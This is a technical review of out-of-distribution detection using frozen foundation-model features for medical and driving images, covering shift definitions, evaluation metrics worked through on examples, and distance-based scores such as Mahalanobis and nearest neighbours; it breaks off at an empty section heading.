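# Foundation-model features for out-of-distribution detection in medical and driving images

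## What the detector must notice, and what counts as a near shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was built for. An image classifier learns from a finite set of examples but returns an answer for any picture, including one unlike any of those examples. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each image an anomaly score. A score above a set threshold raises an alarm, so that a doctor can look at the scan or a car can slow down. Since about 2023, many researchers have based these detectors on foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and used as a starting point for many tasks.

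### An unfamiliar eye disease and an object on the road

Eye clinics screen for disease with photographs of the fundus, the back of the eye. In *Uncertainty-inspired Open Set Learning for Retinal Anomaly Identification*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network on fundus photographs in nine categories, including normal eyes, glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. A standard classifier computes a probability for each category and outputs the most probable one. It therefore mislabels any disease outside the nine categories, sometimes giving the wrong label a high probability, and it assigns one of the nine labels even to a picture of something other than an eye.

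Wang and colleagues had their network also output an uncertainty score, and sent every image above a threshold to an ophthalmologist. The threshold caught 86.67% of 1,380 fundus photographs showing diseases outside the nine categories, and 99.81% of 6,396 images from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the retina in cross-section and produces an entirely different kind of picture. It also sent 9.75% of the ordinary test images to the doctor, a rate that should be reported alongside any detection rate.

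Their network was not a foundation model. *Clinician-Friendly Foundation Models for Ophthalmic Image Diagnostics without Fine-Tuning or Technical Barriers* (2025) tested GlobeReady, a foundation model for eye images, on a wider range of unseen conditions: 49 fundus diseases absent from its reference set. It flagged several of them every time. On OCT scans of 13 unseen diseases, its detection rate ranged from 66.7% to 100% across diseases, so some unseen diseases are evidently harder to detect than others.

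In driving, a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of the camera image, typically one of the 19 evaluation classes of Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes. None of those classes fits a sleigh or a tree stump. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, collected 100 images with 26 types of such objects to test whether anomaly scores pick them out. Under their rules, anything that fits a Cityscapes class is normal, including a car in a colour never seen on a car before. Some objects are hard to classify this way, such as a rickshaw, which might or might not count as a car. Partly for that reason, they added a separate task in which any obstacle on the road counts, familiar or not.

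### What "in-distribution" refers to

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the kind of data the monitored system was built for, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from that data in a way the detector is meant to flag. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark on everyday photographs, defines OOD formally over pairs of an image and its label. Roughly, a distribution of such pairs is OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none.

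A new disease meets this definition because its label never occurs in the ID data. But the detector's only input is x. If the photograph of the new disease lies among photographs of familiar ones, no score computed from x can separate them cleanly, which is why small shifts are hard to detect.

A foundation model serves as the encoder, the network F that turns an image x into a vector of numbers, F(x). The vector is called a frozen feature when developers leave the encoder's weights unchanged. The detector applies a scoring rule S to the vector and raises an alarm when S(F(x)) reaches a threshold λ. S cannot recover differences between images that F discards, so detection depends partly on which differences the encoder's training rewarded it for keeping.

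CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs (Jung, Dipnall et al., 2024, *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*). It encodes images and texts as vectors with separate encoders, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. This favours image features that captions tend to mention. Medical vision-language models (VLMs) are mostly trained the same way, on pairs such as a chest X-ray and its radiology report or a journal figure and its caption.

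DINOv2 is trained without text. Its predecessor, DINO, trained a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights were a slow-moving average of the student's past weights. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* that DINOv2 adds masked image modelling, which hides patches of the image from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's features for them. This training favours feature vectors that change little when the crop or colour changes. Whether that helps a detector depends on what it should flag.

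*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an image as OOD for a CLIP-based detector if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. The encoder's pretraining data does not determine what is OOD, so a rickshaw can be OOD even though CLIP's pretraining data surely included many rickshaws. For a detector that measures distance between features, the monitored system's training images define what is in-distribution, as the class names do for CLIP.

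### Two distinctions that papers mix

A semantic shift brings new content, such as an unseen disease or object. A covariate shift leaves the content familiar and changes its appearance, through another scanner, say, or fog. Separately from this, a shift can be near (a small difference from the ID data) or far (a large one). The two distinctions cross:

| | Clinical image | Road image |
|---|---|---|
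| Near semantic shift | Fundus photograph of a disease outside the training categories | Stuffed toy on an otherwise ordinary street |
| Far semantic shift | Abdominal CT with kidney cancer, sent to a lung-tumour model | Beach photograph, sent to a street-scene model |
| Near covariate shift | Chest X-ray of a familiar disease, with poor contrast | Familiar street in light mist |
| Far covariate shift | CT slice of a familiar lung disease, sent to a chest X-ray classifier | Familiar street in a snowstorm at night |

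Far semantic shifts, such as a beach instead of a street, nearly always change the appearance too. Standard vocabulary handles the far covariate row worst. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, point out that the CT slice and the low-contrast X-ray both count as covariate shifts under the usual scheme, since the disease is the same. But an X-ray classifier may well classify the low-contrast X-ray correctly, while it cannot give a meaningful result for the CT slice. The paper puts changes of imaging method or body part in a separate category, "contextual shift", and recommends rejecting such images outright.

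Most authors use the terms "near" and "far" but define them differently. For Jung and colleagues, a near shift is an unseen class from the same domain, such as a new kind of flower for a flower classifier, and a far shift adds a change in appearance. *COOkeD* (2025) makes the same distinction. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) separates near from far by the degree of covariate shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) treats them as degrees of semantic shift.

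*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) uses anatomy to separate near shifts from far ones. The monitored system outlines lung tumours in CT scans. A scan showing a different disease in the same place, such as a pulmonary embolism, is a near shift, and a scan centred on another organ is a far shift. Far shifts occur in practice because hospital image archives sometimes send scans of the wrong body part to a lung program. The embolism scans come from a different public collection than the cancer scans, so the near cases may differ in how hospitals acquired the images as well as in the disease.

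Zhang and colleagues use two rules within one benchmark to decide which shifts count as near. They sort test sets by content for small photo sets, and by how difficult each test set was for existing detectors for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are too varied to sort by content. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) observes that studies define near shifts in considerably different ways, and that "near" mostly ends up meaning "difficult". Near-shift scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

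### Three measures, worked through on ten images

Suppose a detector scores five ID and five OOD images, higher meaning more anomalous:

- ID: 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70
- OOD: 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a random ID image. The OOD image at 0.30 scores higher than two ID images, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, or 84% as many papers write it. A detector that scored images at random would have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

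FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only five ID images, the threshold has to accept them all, so it must be just above 0.70. It then also accepts the OOD images at 0.30 and 0.60, and FPR95 is 40%.

The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class is called "positive". Keser and colleagues call ID positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues call OOD positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. On the ten scores above, catching every OOD image means also flagging the ID images scored 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%.

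Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it suits rare anomalies. It is calculated by going down the ranking from the most anomalous score and, at each OOD image, recording the fraction of images so far that are OOD. Here the fractions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/8, and their mean is 0.885. If every ID score is copied a hundred times, as if five anomalous pixels lay among five hundred normal ones, AUROC and FPR95 stay the same, but AP drops to 0.61 because a single normal score of 0.70 becomes a hundred false alarms.

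Chance level for AP is the share of anomalies, which varies widely between road data sets. About 14% of the evaluated pixels are anomalous in the unknown-object images of Chan and colleagues, and about 0.3% in their obstacle images. An AP of 0.5 would therefore be a modest result on the unknown-object set but a strong one on the obstacle set.

### Should fog raise the alarm?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shifts, so a result that is good under one definition can be bad under another. Keser and colleagues count foggy or unusually lit streets as OOD because nobody can guarantee that the perception network will cope with them. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID because a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog.

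If an encoder's features hardly change in fog, that can hurt or help the detector, depending on which images count as OOD. When clear streets are ID and foggy streets are OOD, the two groups get similar scores, AUROC is near 0.5, and the detector looks useless. If foggy streets also count as ID and unknown objects are OOD, the same insensitivity helps, because fog doesn't push a harmless scene's score above the threshold.

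*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the disagreement to a 2020 method, Generalized ODIN, whose evaluation counted every covariate-shifted image as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objected that this contradicts a basic aim of machine learning, to generalise beyond the training data, and found that detectors meant to find new content relied heavily on changes in appearance. In ImageNet tests by Zhang and colleagues, a simple baseline that scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability had an AUROC on near shifts of 76.02% with ordinary ID images, and 60.79% when the ID group also included corrupted, restyled and resampled images of the same classes. Most methods lost more than 10%.

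However, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.18% on the ordinary images to 54.35% on the enlarged group, so a detector that accepted every image in that group, as the protocol rewards, would let through wrong answers on nearly half of them. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a compromise called failure detection, in which a covariate-shifted image counts as ID only if the classifier gets it right. A hospital would want this, but the correct label for an image can then change whenever someone retrains the classifier.

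Wang and colleagues' network flagged 23.22% of fundus photographs from a different source that showed the same nine categories. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 87.19% on all the images and 97.01% on those it did not flag. On a harder set with early or ambiguous signs, it flagged 47.55%, and F1 was 77.15% on all the images and 91.91% on the unflagged ones. Under a protocol that counts familiar diseases as ID, all these flags are errors. A clinic might still find them useful if it has enough doctors to read a quarter or half of its images by hand.

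In medicine, the case for flagging covariate shifts seems stronger than the case against. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMIBOOD* that medical training data are often too scarce for robust generalisation. Their set of medical benchmarks scores the detection of covariate shifts separately. For any single result on fog or a new scanner, it helps to know which group those images were placed in and whether the monitored system still worked on them.

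### The near-shift gap

Detectors built on ordinary classifiers usually do worse on near shifts than on far ones. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 78.17% on near shifts and 95.74% on far shifts for ASH, a method that prunes a classifier's internal activations. Part of that gap arises because they sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by difficulty. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, they sorted by content, and the highest-probability baseline did better on near shifts (other objects, 80.27%) than on far ones (digits, textures and scenery, 77.76%).

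Zhang and colleagues also ran an early trial of foundation models on ImageNet. CLIP, which matched images to class names without any training on ID images, clearly beat a conventional classifier on far shifts, but the comparison on near shifts was inconclusive. A simple classifier trained on DINOv2 features beat the conventional one on both. These results are encouraging, but ImageNet consists of everyday photographs, which are close to what these encoders learned from and very different from images of a retina with a rare disease.

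It is still unclear whether pretrained features close the near-shift gap in clinical and road images or mainly improve the detection of far shifts, such as the wrong kind of scan. To close the gap, a detector would have to recognize an unseen disease in a familiar type of scan, or an unknown object on a familiar street, about as well as it recognizes far shifts. It would also have to avoid flagging so many ordinary images that people ignore its warnings.

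## Scoring an image by its distance from known features

A detector can measure an image's distance from familiar ones without any OOD examples. The developer encodes images known to be in-distribution, then flags any new image whose feature vector lies too far from theirs. Even if a near shift changes the feature vector, the score must be sensitive to the direction of that change to detect it, and scores differ greatly in this sensitivity.

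### Encode, fit, score

The developer first runs n ID images, usually the monitored system's training images, through the frozen encoder and stores a vector of d numbers for each. For common encoders, d is between a few hundred and about 1,500. One pass is enough because the weights never change. The encoder can be separate from the monitored system, so a hospital or carmaker can add a detector even if the supplier doesn't give access to the system's inner layers. A separate encoder means running a second network on every image.

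The next step is to describe the stored vectors, using anything from their mean to a trained model of their distribution. Most descriptions need only the images, but class-conditional scores also need a class label for each image. A chest X-ray collection sorted by diagnosis can supply these labels, whereas a street scene with forty objects has no single label.

The detector then encodes each new image and compares its vector with the description. To set the threshold, the developer needs more ID images that were not used in the fitting, because any fitted description matches its own training images too well. Keser and colleagues also use a few OOD images for this step, but a developer may not have any.

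### Comparing directions and comparing neighbours

Write z for the feature vector of the new image and μ for the mean of the ID vectors. The cheapest score compares their directions:

cosine score = 1 − (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

The cosine distance between an image's feature vector z and the mean in-distribution (ID) vector is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Keser and colleagues also average the cosine similarity between z and every ID vector, which takes n comparisons instead of one. If the developer scales all ID vectors to length 1 before taking their mean, both versions rank images identically, so the single comparison is enough. The score relies on ID vectors forming one cluster around a single direction, with equal spread on all sides. A collection of frontal and side-view X-rays forms two clusters, and the mean then points between them.

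The k-nearest-neighbour score drops the mean altogether. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as the ordinary distance from z to its k-th closest ID vector:

kNN score = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With a small k, one odd training image can make an odd test image look familiar, while a large k can make a normal image from a small group look unfamiliar. The ID vectors can form any number of clusters of any shape, provided there are enough vectors for a normal new image to land near k of them. The detector has to store every ID vector, and a plain search compares z with each one. A million vectors of 1,024 numbers take up about 4 GB. Many developers scale all vectors to length 1 before the search. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the search finds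 neighbours by angle.

### The Mahalanobis distance in two dimensions

Neither score takes into account that features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance does. The label-free form, as Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) give it in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of all ID vectors:

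D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image. The ID images have mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second, and no correlation between the two. To compute D, we divide the squared deviation along each axis by that axis's variance and add the results. An image at (2, 0) gets 2²/4 = 1. An image at (0, 0.6) gets 0.6²/0.04 = 9, although it is less than a third as far from the mean. It scores higher because 0.6 is three standard deviations along the second axis, while 2 is only one along the first, which is an ordinary amount of variation.

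The first axis might follow how tightly the photographer framed the eye, and the second some texture of the retina that is nearly constant in the ID images. An unseen disease that slightly alters this texture is a near shift. It moves the vector by only 0.6, so plain distance from the mean would score it lower than a normal photograph with unusual framing. The Mahalanobis distance detects it. With enough ID images, a nearest-neighbour score would detect it too, because Gaussian ID images are about 55 times sparser around (0, 0.6) than around (2, 0). But no data set is dense enough for that in hundreds of dimensions.

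The smallest variances affect the distance most and are the easiest to misestimate. If a small sample yields an estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.04 for the second variance, the image at (0, 0.6) gets a distance of 36, and an ordinary ID image at (0, 0.2) gets 4. The same error of 0.03 in the first variance changes a distance of 1 by less than 1%.

This is much harder with real encoders. At d = 768, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct numbers to estimate. With 768 images or fewer, the sample has no variance in at least one direction, so the matrix has no inverse. With more images, the inverse exists but is still noisy. For Gaussian features, new ID images get larger distances than the training images by a factor of roughly n/(n − d − 2). This factor is about 2 with 1,536 images and falls to 1.11 with 7,680.

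In an extreme case, Woodland and colleagues used features from a network that outlines the liver in MRI scans. The network was not a foundation model, but the distance is calculated the same way. Each scan gave 98,304 numbers, and they had only 337 training scans. The average distance was 1,203 for training scans and about 1.5 billion for test scans, whether or not the network had outlined the liver well. They defined a scan as OOD if the network outlined the liver poorly, and the distance detected these scans with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance. Inverting the matrix took about 2.6 hours, and storing the inverse took 75.5 GB.

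Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variance, raised the AUROC to 0.93, but this was the best result from several settings and was measured on only 27 test scans. PCA can also discard the direction in which an image differs from the known ones, a drawback that could not be seen in this test. In the two-dimensional example, it would delete the second axis and give the image at (0, 0.6) a distance of 0.

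Barkley and colleagues instead add a constant to every variance, which keeps small variances from dominating the distance. In the example, adding 0.01 lowers the second image's distance from 9 to 7.2 and barely changes the first's. Adding 1 gives 0.8 for the first image and 0.35 for the second, so the second now looks closer than the first and the score misses the near shift. A developer with few images has to choose a constant between these extremes, usually without any OOD images to check it on.

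### Using class labels

With labels, the developer can compute a mean μ_c for each class c, and a shared covariance Σ_w from the deviations of all images from their own class means. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

D_class(z) = minimum over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Mahalanobis distance scoring assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. In practice, the classes must share a covariance matrix because a single class rarely has enough images to estimate its own. Scoring a test image takes one multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the feature dimension, and then a comparison with each class mean, so extra classes add little computation.

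The relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant proposed for near shifts, subtracts the label-free distance D(z) from D_class(z). The two terms cancel in directions where every class has the same mean and spread, which removes variation unrelated to the classes. This helps when OOD images differ in the way classes differ from one another, but it can hide images that differ in other ways. For example, if all classes in the two-dimensional example had the same mean and spread along the second axis, the image at (0, 0.6) would score 9 − 9 = 0.

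### Mixtures, boundaries and flows

A Gaussian mixture model describes the ID features as K Gaussian clusters, each with a weight π_k, a mean and a covariance of its own:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K)

The anomaly score is −log p(z), where p(z) is the density of an image's features z under a mixture model. Keser and colleagues fit the mixture with expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating how strongly each image belongs to each cluster and recomputing the clusters. They choose the number of clusters, K, by the Akaike information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters. Scoring by class-conditional Mahalanobis distance is similar to using such a mixture, except that the labels fix the clusters in advance.

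A Gaussian mixture needs no labels and suits data pooled from several sources. When Woodland and colleagues plotted their training scans in two dimensions, the scans clustered by the public collection they came from, and a single Gaussian describes such clusters badly. But fitting a mixture of K Gaussians with full covariances means estimating K covariance matrices, each from a fraction of the images. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that attempts to use mixtures on the features of trained ImageNet classifiers have so far failed.

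A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary instead of estimating a density. It maps each vector z to φ(z) in a higher-dimensional space and looks for a plane that separates most ID images from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

minimize ½‖w‖² + (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)/(νn) − ρ, subject to w · φ(zᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w gives the plane's orientation and ρ its offset, and ξᵢ measures how far ID image i falls on the wrong side. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, caps the share of training images on the wrong side. The anomaly score is ρ − w · φ(z). In practice, a kernel function measures the similarity of two vectors directly, without computing φ, so the result depends on the choice of kernel. Training compares pairs of ID images, which becomes computationally demanding for large n. Scoring compares z with the images that define the boundary.

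A normalizing flow is a neural network g that learns to turn the ID features into a standard Gaussian distribution. Because g is invertible, the density of the original features follows exactly:

log p(z) = log N(g(z); 0, I) + log |det J(z)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes space around z. Keser and colleagues use Real-NVP, a design that makes this determinant quick to compute. Each layer splits the vector into parts a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b · exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are small neural networks. Undoing the layer takes one subtraction and one division, and the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. A flow can model curved and lopsided distributions that a handful of Gaussians would not fit. However, it needs enough ID images to train without memorizing them, and its users must choose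 an architecture and decide when to stop training.

All density scores can fail because density models sometimes assign OOD inputs a higher likelihood than their own training data, as Barkley and colleagues recall. A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how. Its density peaks at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about 32 standard deviations away, because small deviations in a thousand directions add up. A vector exactly at the centre would get the best possible score, whether measured by density or by Mahalanobis distance, while resembling no ID image.

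### Why the length of the features matters

Müller and Hein investigated why the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and poorly on others. They tested 44 public ImageNet models on five OOD sets of everyday photographs and measured FPR95 (lower is better), with ID as the positive class. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of OOD detection performance. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy, had an average FPR95 of 41.6%, while a plainer vision transformer (ViT) with 84.5% accuracy, trained with a recipe called augreg, had 25.7%.

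Müller and Hein traced the difference to the norm, or length, of the feature vectors. If high-dimensional features followed a Gaussian distribution, their lengths would vary little within each class. They sampled features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with those of the real features. The real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. For the augreg ViT, the lengths were roughly consistent with the Gaussian assumption.

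A one-dimensional example shows how sharing one variance across classes can misrank images. Suppose class A has a standard deviation of 2, class B has one of 0.2, and both have equally many images. The shared variance is (4 + 0.04)/2 = 2.02. An OOD image that lies 1 away from the mean of B is five of B's standard deviations out, but its squared distance divided by the shared variance is only 1/2.02 ≈ 0.5. A normal image of class A that lies 3 from its mean is only 1.5 of A's standard deviations out, but it scores 9/2.02 ≈ 4.5. The detector would therefore flag the normal image before the OOD one.

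In SwinV2-B, distance increased with the length of an image's feature vector, whether the image was ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short vectors and were therefore mistaken for ID. Plain black or single-colour images should be the easiest far shifts to detect, but they can be missed for the same reason because they tend to activate a network weakly. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the OOD vectors and worsened when they shortened them.

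Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each vector by its length before computing anything:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The developer normalizes the ID vectors before estimating the means and covariance, and the detector normalizes every new vector. This reduced the average FPR95 across the 44 models from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 models improved. On NINCO, an OOD set from which researchers removed stray ImageNet objects by hand, SwinV2-B's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. A separate trial used 17 kinds of simple synthetic image and counted an FPR95 of at least 10% as a failure. Normalization reduced the number of failures from 10 to zero for SwinV2-B and from 14 to zero for a CLIP-based model.

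Two of the three models that got worse with normalization were augreg ViTs, whose feature vectors already had well-behaved lengths. Normalizing them discarded information without correcting a problem.

Normalizing the features also leaves most of the gap between near and far shifts. With normalized features, SwinV2-B accepted 1.6% of the photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species, but 62.0% of those from SSB-hard, whose object classes closely resemble ImageNet's. A score computed from the same network's class outputs accepted fewer of the SSB-hard photographs (47.8%), but it cannot be computed for a frozen encoder without a classifier.

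### The shape of the feature cloud

Most of the 44 models were classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the result might not hold for encoders used without fine-tuning. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports a similar comparison that included some encoders without ImageNet fine-tuning. It also used ImageNet as the ID data and the same five OOD sets. Across 21 models, normalization lowered the average FPR95 from 40.4% to 37.6%. The study also reproduced the augreg exception, where normalization raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%.

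Normalization did not help DINOv2, whose FPR95 rose from 33.8% to 34.5%, and from 42.4% to 44.5% on NINCO. The relative distance was worse still for DINOv2, at 41.4%, although it helped several other encoders not fine-tuned on ImageNet. For example, it lowered EVA02's FPR95 from 53.4% to 44.0%. A developer therefore cannot assume that the best variant for one encoder will work best for another.

Janiak and colleagues split the distance by direction to find which directions help most with detection. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix give d perpendicular axes, with variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_d. The distance is the squared deviation along each axis divided by its variance, summed over all axes, as in the two-dimensional example. The researchers then recomputed FPR95 with only the highest-variance axes or only the lowest. Some models came close to their best result with few axes, while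 others needed most of them. One ViT, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best with mainly the low-variance axes, which PCA would remove.

Two properties of the ID features predicted much of the variation between models. One is the slope s of the spectrum, the sorted list of within-class variances. Janiak and colleagues fit a straight line to log vᵢ against i, so a large |s| means that the variances fall off steeply. The other is the local intrinsic dimension m, roughly the number of independent directions in which an image's neighbours spread out. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, which gives m = 2 however many coordinates the sheet's points have. They estimate it from the distances r₁ to r₅₀ to an image's 50 nearest neighbours:

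m(z) = −1 / (average of log(r_j / r₅₀) over j = 1, …, 50)

They average m over the data set and multiply it by |s|. Models with a lower product tended to detect OOD images better.

A steeper spectrum makes it harder to place a threshold between ID and OOD images because it allows more variation in the scores of ID images. The squared Mahalanobis distance equals the squared length of an image's deviation from the mean times a "stretch" factor that depends on the deviation's direction. In the two-dimensional example, this factor runs from 1/4 = 0.25 along the first axis to 1/0.04 = 25 along the second, so two ID images whose deviations have the same length can have squared distances that differ by a factor of 100.

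Janiak and colleagues also made the degree of normalization adjustable by dividing z by ‖z‖^β, so that β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. For each model, they choose β between −2 and 2 from the ID data alone, using the same product m|s|. The average FPR95 was 37.2%, only 0.4 points below plain normalization. For one large EVA02 model, the chosen β did worse than both 0 and 1.

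The selection rule is also hard to reconcile with the finding that inspired it. Between models, a lower product went with better detection, but within a model the rule usually picks the β at which the product peaks. The authors acknowledge that a pattern between models may not identify the best β within one. The product helps explain why encoders differ, but it seems too weak to replace a test on realistic OOD images.

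### Matching the score to images, labels and time

| Score | Labels | Stored after fitting | Work per image, after encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the mean | No | One vector | One comparison |
| k-nearest neighbours | No | All n vectors | Up to n comparisons |
| Mahalanobis, label-free | No | Mean and one d × d matrix | One matrix multiplication |
| Mahalanobis, class-conditional | Yes | Class means and one d × d matrix | One matrix multiplication, one comparison per class |
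| Gaussian mixture | No | K means and K matrices | K matrix multiplications |
| One-class support vector machine | No | The ID vectors that define the boundary | One kernel comparison for each of them |
| Normalizing flow | No | A small neural network | One pass through it |

When only a few hundred ID images are available, as is common for a rare scan type, cosine similarity and nearest neighbours are the safest choices because neither needs a covariance matrix. On the liver scans where the raw Mahalanobis distance was no better than chance, Woodland and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.87 from nearest neighbours on the same features, in about 0.02 seconds per scan. Averaging neighbouring feature values before scoring raised the AUROC to 0.94. But for a different model, trained on CT, no combination of distance score and dimension reduction got above 0.68, even with 2,840 training scans.

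The Mahalanobis distance is a good option when there are several times more images than feature dimensions. Without labels, a single Gaussian is a sensible start, and Barkley and colleagues found that with larger, newer encoders it nearly matched a much more complex detector. A mixture of Gaussians may fit better if the images come from several hospitals or cities and each cluster has enough images to estimate its own covariance matrix.

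The class-conditional distance tends to work better than nearest neighbours when the ID set is very large and has class labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million labelled images, Müller and Hein measured an average FPR95 of 34.9% for the normalized class-conditional distance and 48.9% for nearest neighbours. Janiak and colleagues measured 37.6% and 42.3%, respectively. Computing the distance both with and without normalization is worthwhile, since each takes minutes once the features are on disk and the DINOv2 result shows that it is hard to predict which will work better.

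A plain search through millions of neighbours is too slow when every camera frame needs a score, though searching a smaller sample may be enough. The other scores add little to the encoder's running time. Flows and support vector machines take developers more time to train and tune. The extra work can be worthwhile when a Gaussian fits the ID features badly. In Keser and colleagues' driving tests, whether a flow beat the simpler scores depended on the encoder.

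## Choosing an encoder: what size and training data change

A distance score can only use the differences its encoder preserves. The most careful comparisons of encoders use ordinary photographs, because photograph datasets have many labelled classes and researchers can hold some out as unknowns.

### Near shifts once seemed to require fine-tuning

A common near-shift test uses CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs, as OOD. The classes differ, but both collections contain animals and vehicles. In 2021 the best AUROC on this pair was about 85%, while several methods came close to 99% when the OOD images showed house numbers.

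Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the near-shift figure to 96%. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, fine-tuned all its weights on the CIFAR-100 classes and computed the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. They also sorted the photographs by eye and scored about 96%, with only the ten CIFAR-10 classes to remember.

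Fine-tuning looked essential when Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two ID classes and one OOD class in two dimensions. The pretrained transformer already kept the three classes apart, but the Mahalanobis distance didn't separate the OOD images from the rest until after fine-tuning. Pretraining with labels also seemed to help. A fine-tuned DINO model, pretrained without labels, reached 88.78%, while a transformer pretrained with labels reached 93.05%. The researchers stopped training the second model early so that both classified CIFAR-100 about equally well.

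### What a larger frozen encoder buys

Five years later, Barkley and colleagues got 94.3% on the same pair using a large DINOv3 encoder with frozen weights and no class labels. They then ran a harder test with 200 ImageNet classes as ID and two OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard's classes resemble ImageNet's. Researchers removed stray ImageNet objects from NINCO by hand, since a detector would lose points for correctly accepting any that remained.

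These are the AUROCs of the label-free Mahalanobis distance for three sizes of DINOv3:

| ID set and OOD set | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the small encoder misranked about 29% of ID–OOD pairs and the large one about 11%. Detection of far shifts was nearly perfect at every size, so a larger encoder had almost no room to improve, and on house numbers it did slightly worse.

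The far shifts in the table have a different ID set from SSB-hard and NINCO, so CIFAR-10 gives a fairer comparison of near and far shifts. Other objects score 0.133 below house numbers with the small encoder, but the difference is only 0.013 with the large one. The large encoder nearly closes the gap, though on photographs that Barkley and colleagues first shrank to 32 × 32 pixels so that resolution wouldn't reveal which images were out of distribution. It still makes many errors on ImageNet-200.

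Size also made the choice of score less important. Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, a detector that trains a small diffusion network on the ID features. The network estimates the gradient s(z) of the log-density at each point, and how sharply the log-density curves there, κ(z). The detector computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

and flags values of T that are unusual among ID images. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, T is ‖z‖²/d, which is near 1 for a typical sample and 0 at the exact centre. ReSCOPED can thus flag a vector at the centre, which the Mahalanobis distance would miss. On the ImageNet-200 tests, the two detectors' average AUROCs differed by 0.093 with the small encoder, 0.037 with the base one and 0.005 with the large one.

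With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the features of the ID images spread out more as the encoder grew, but those of the OOD images moved outward even further.

### Pretraining data, labels and fine-tuning

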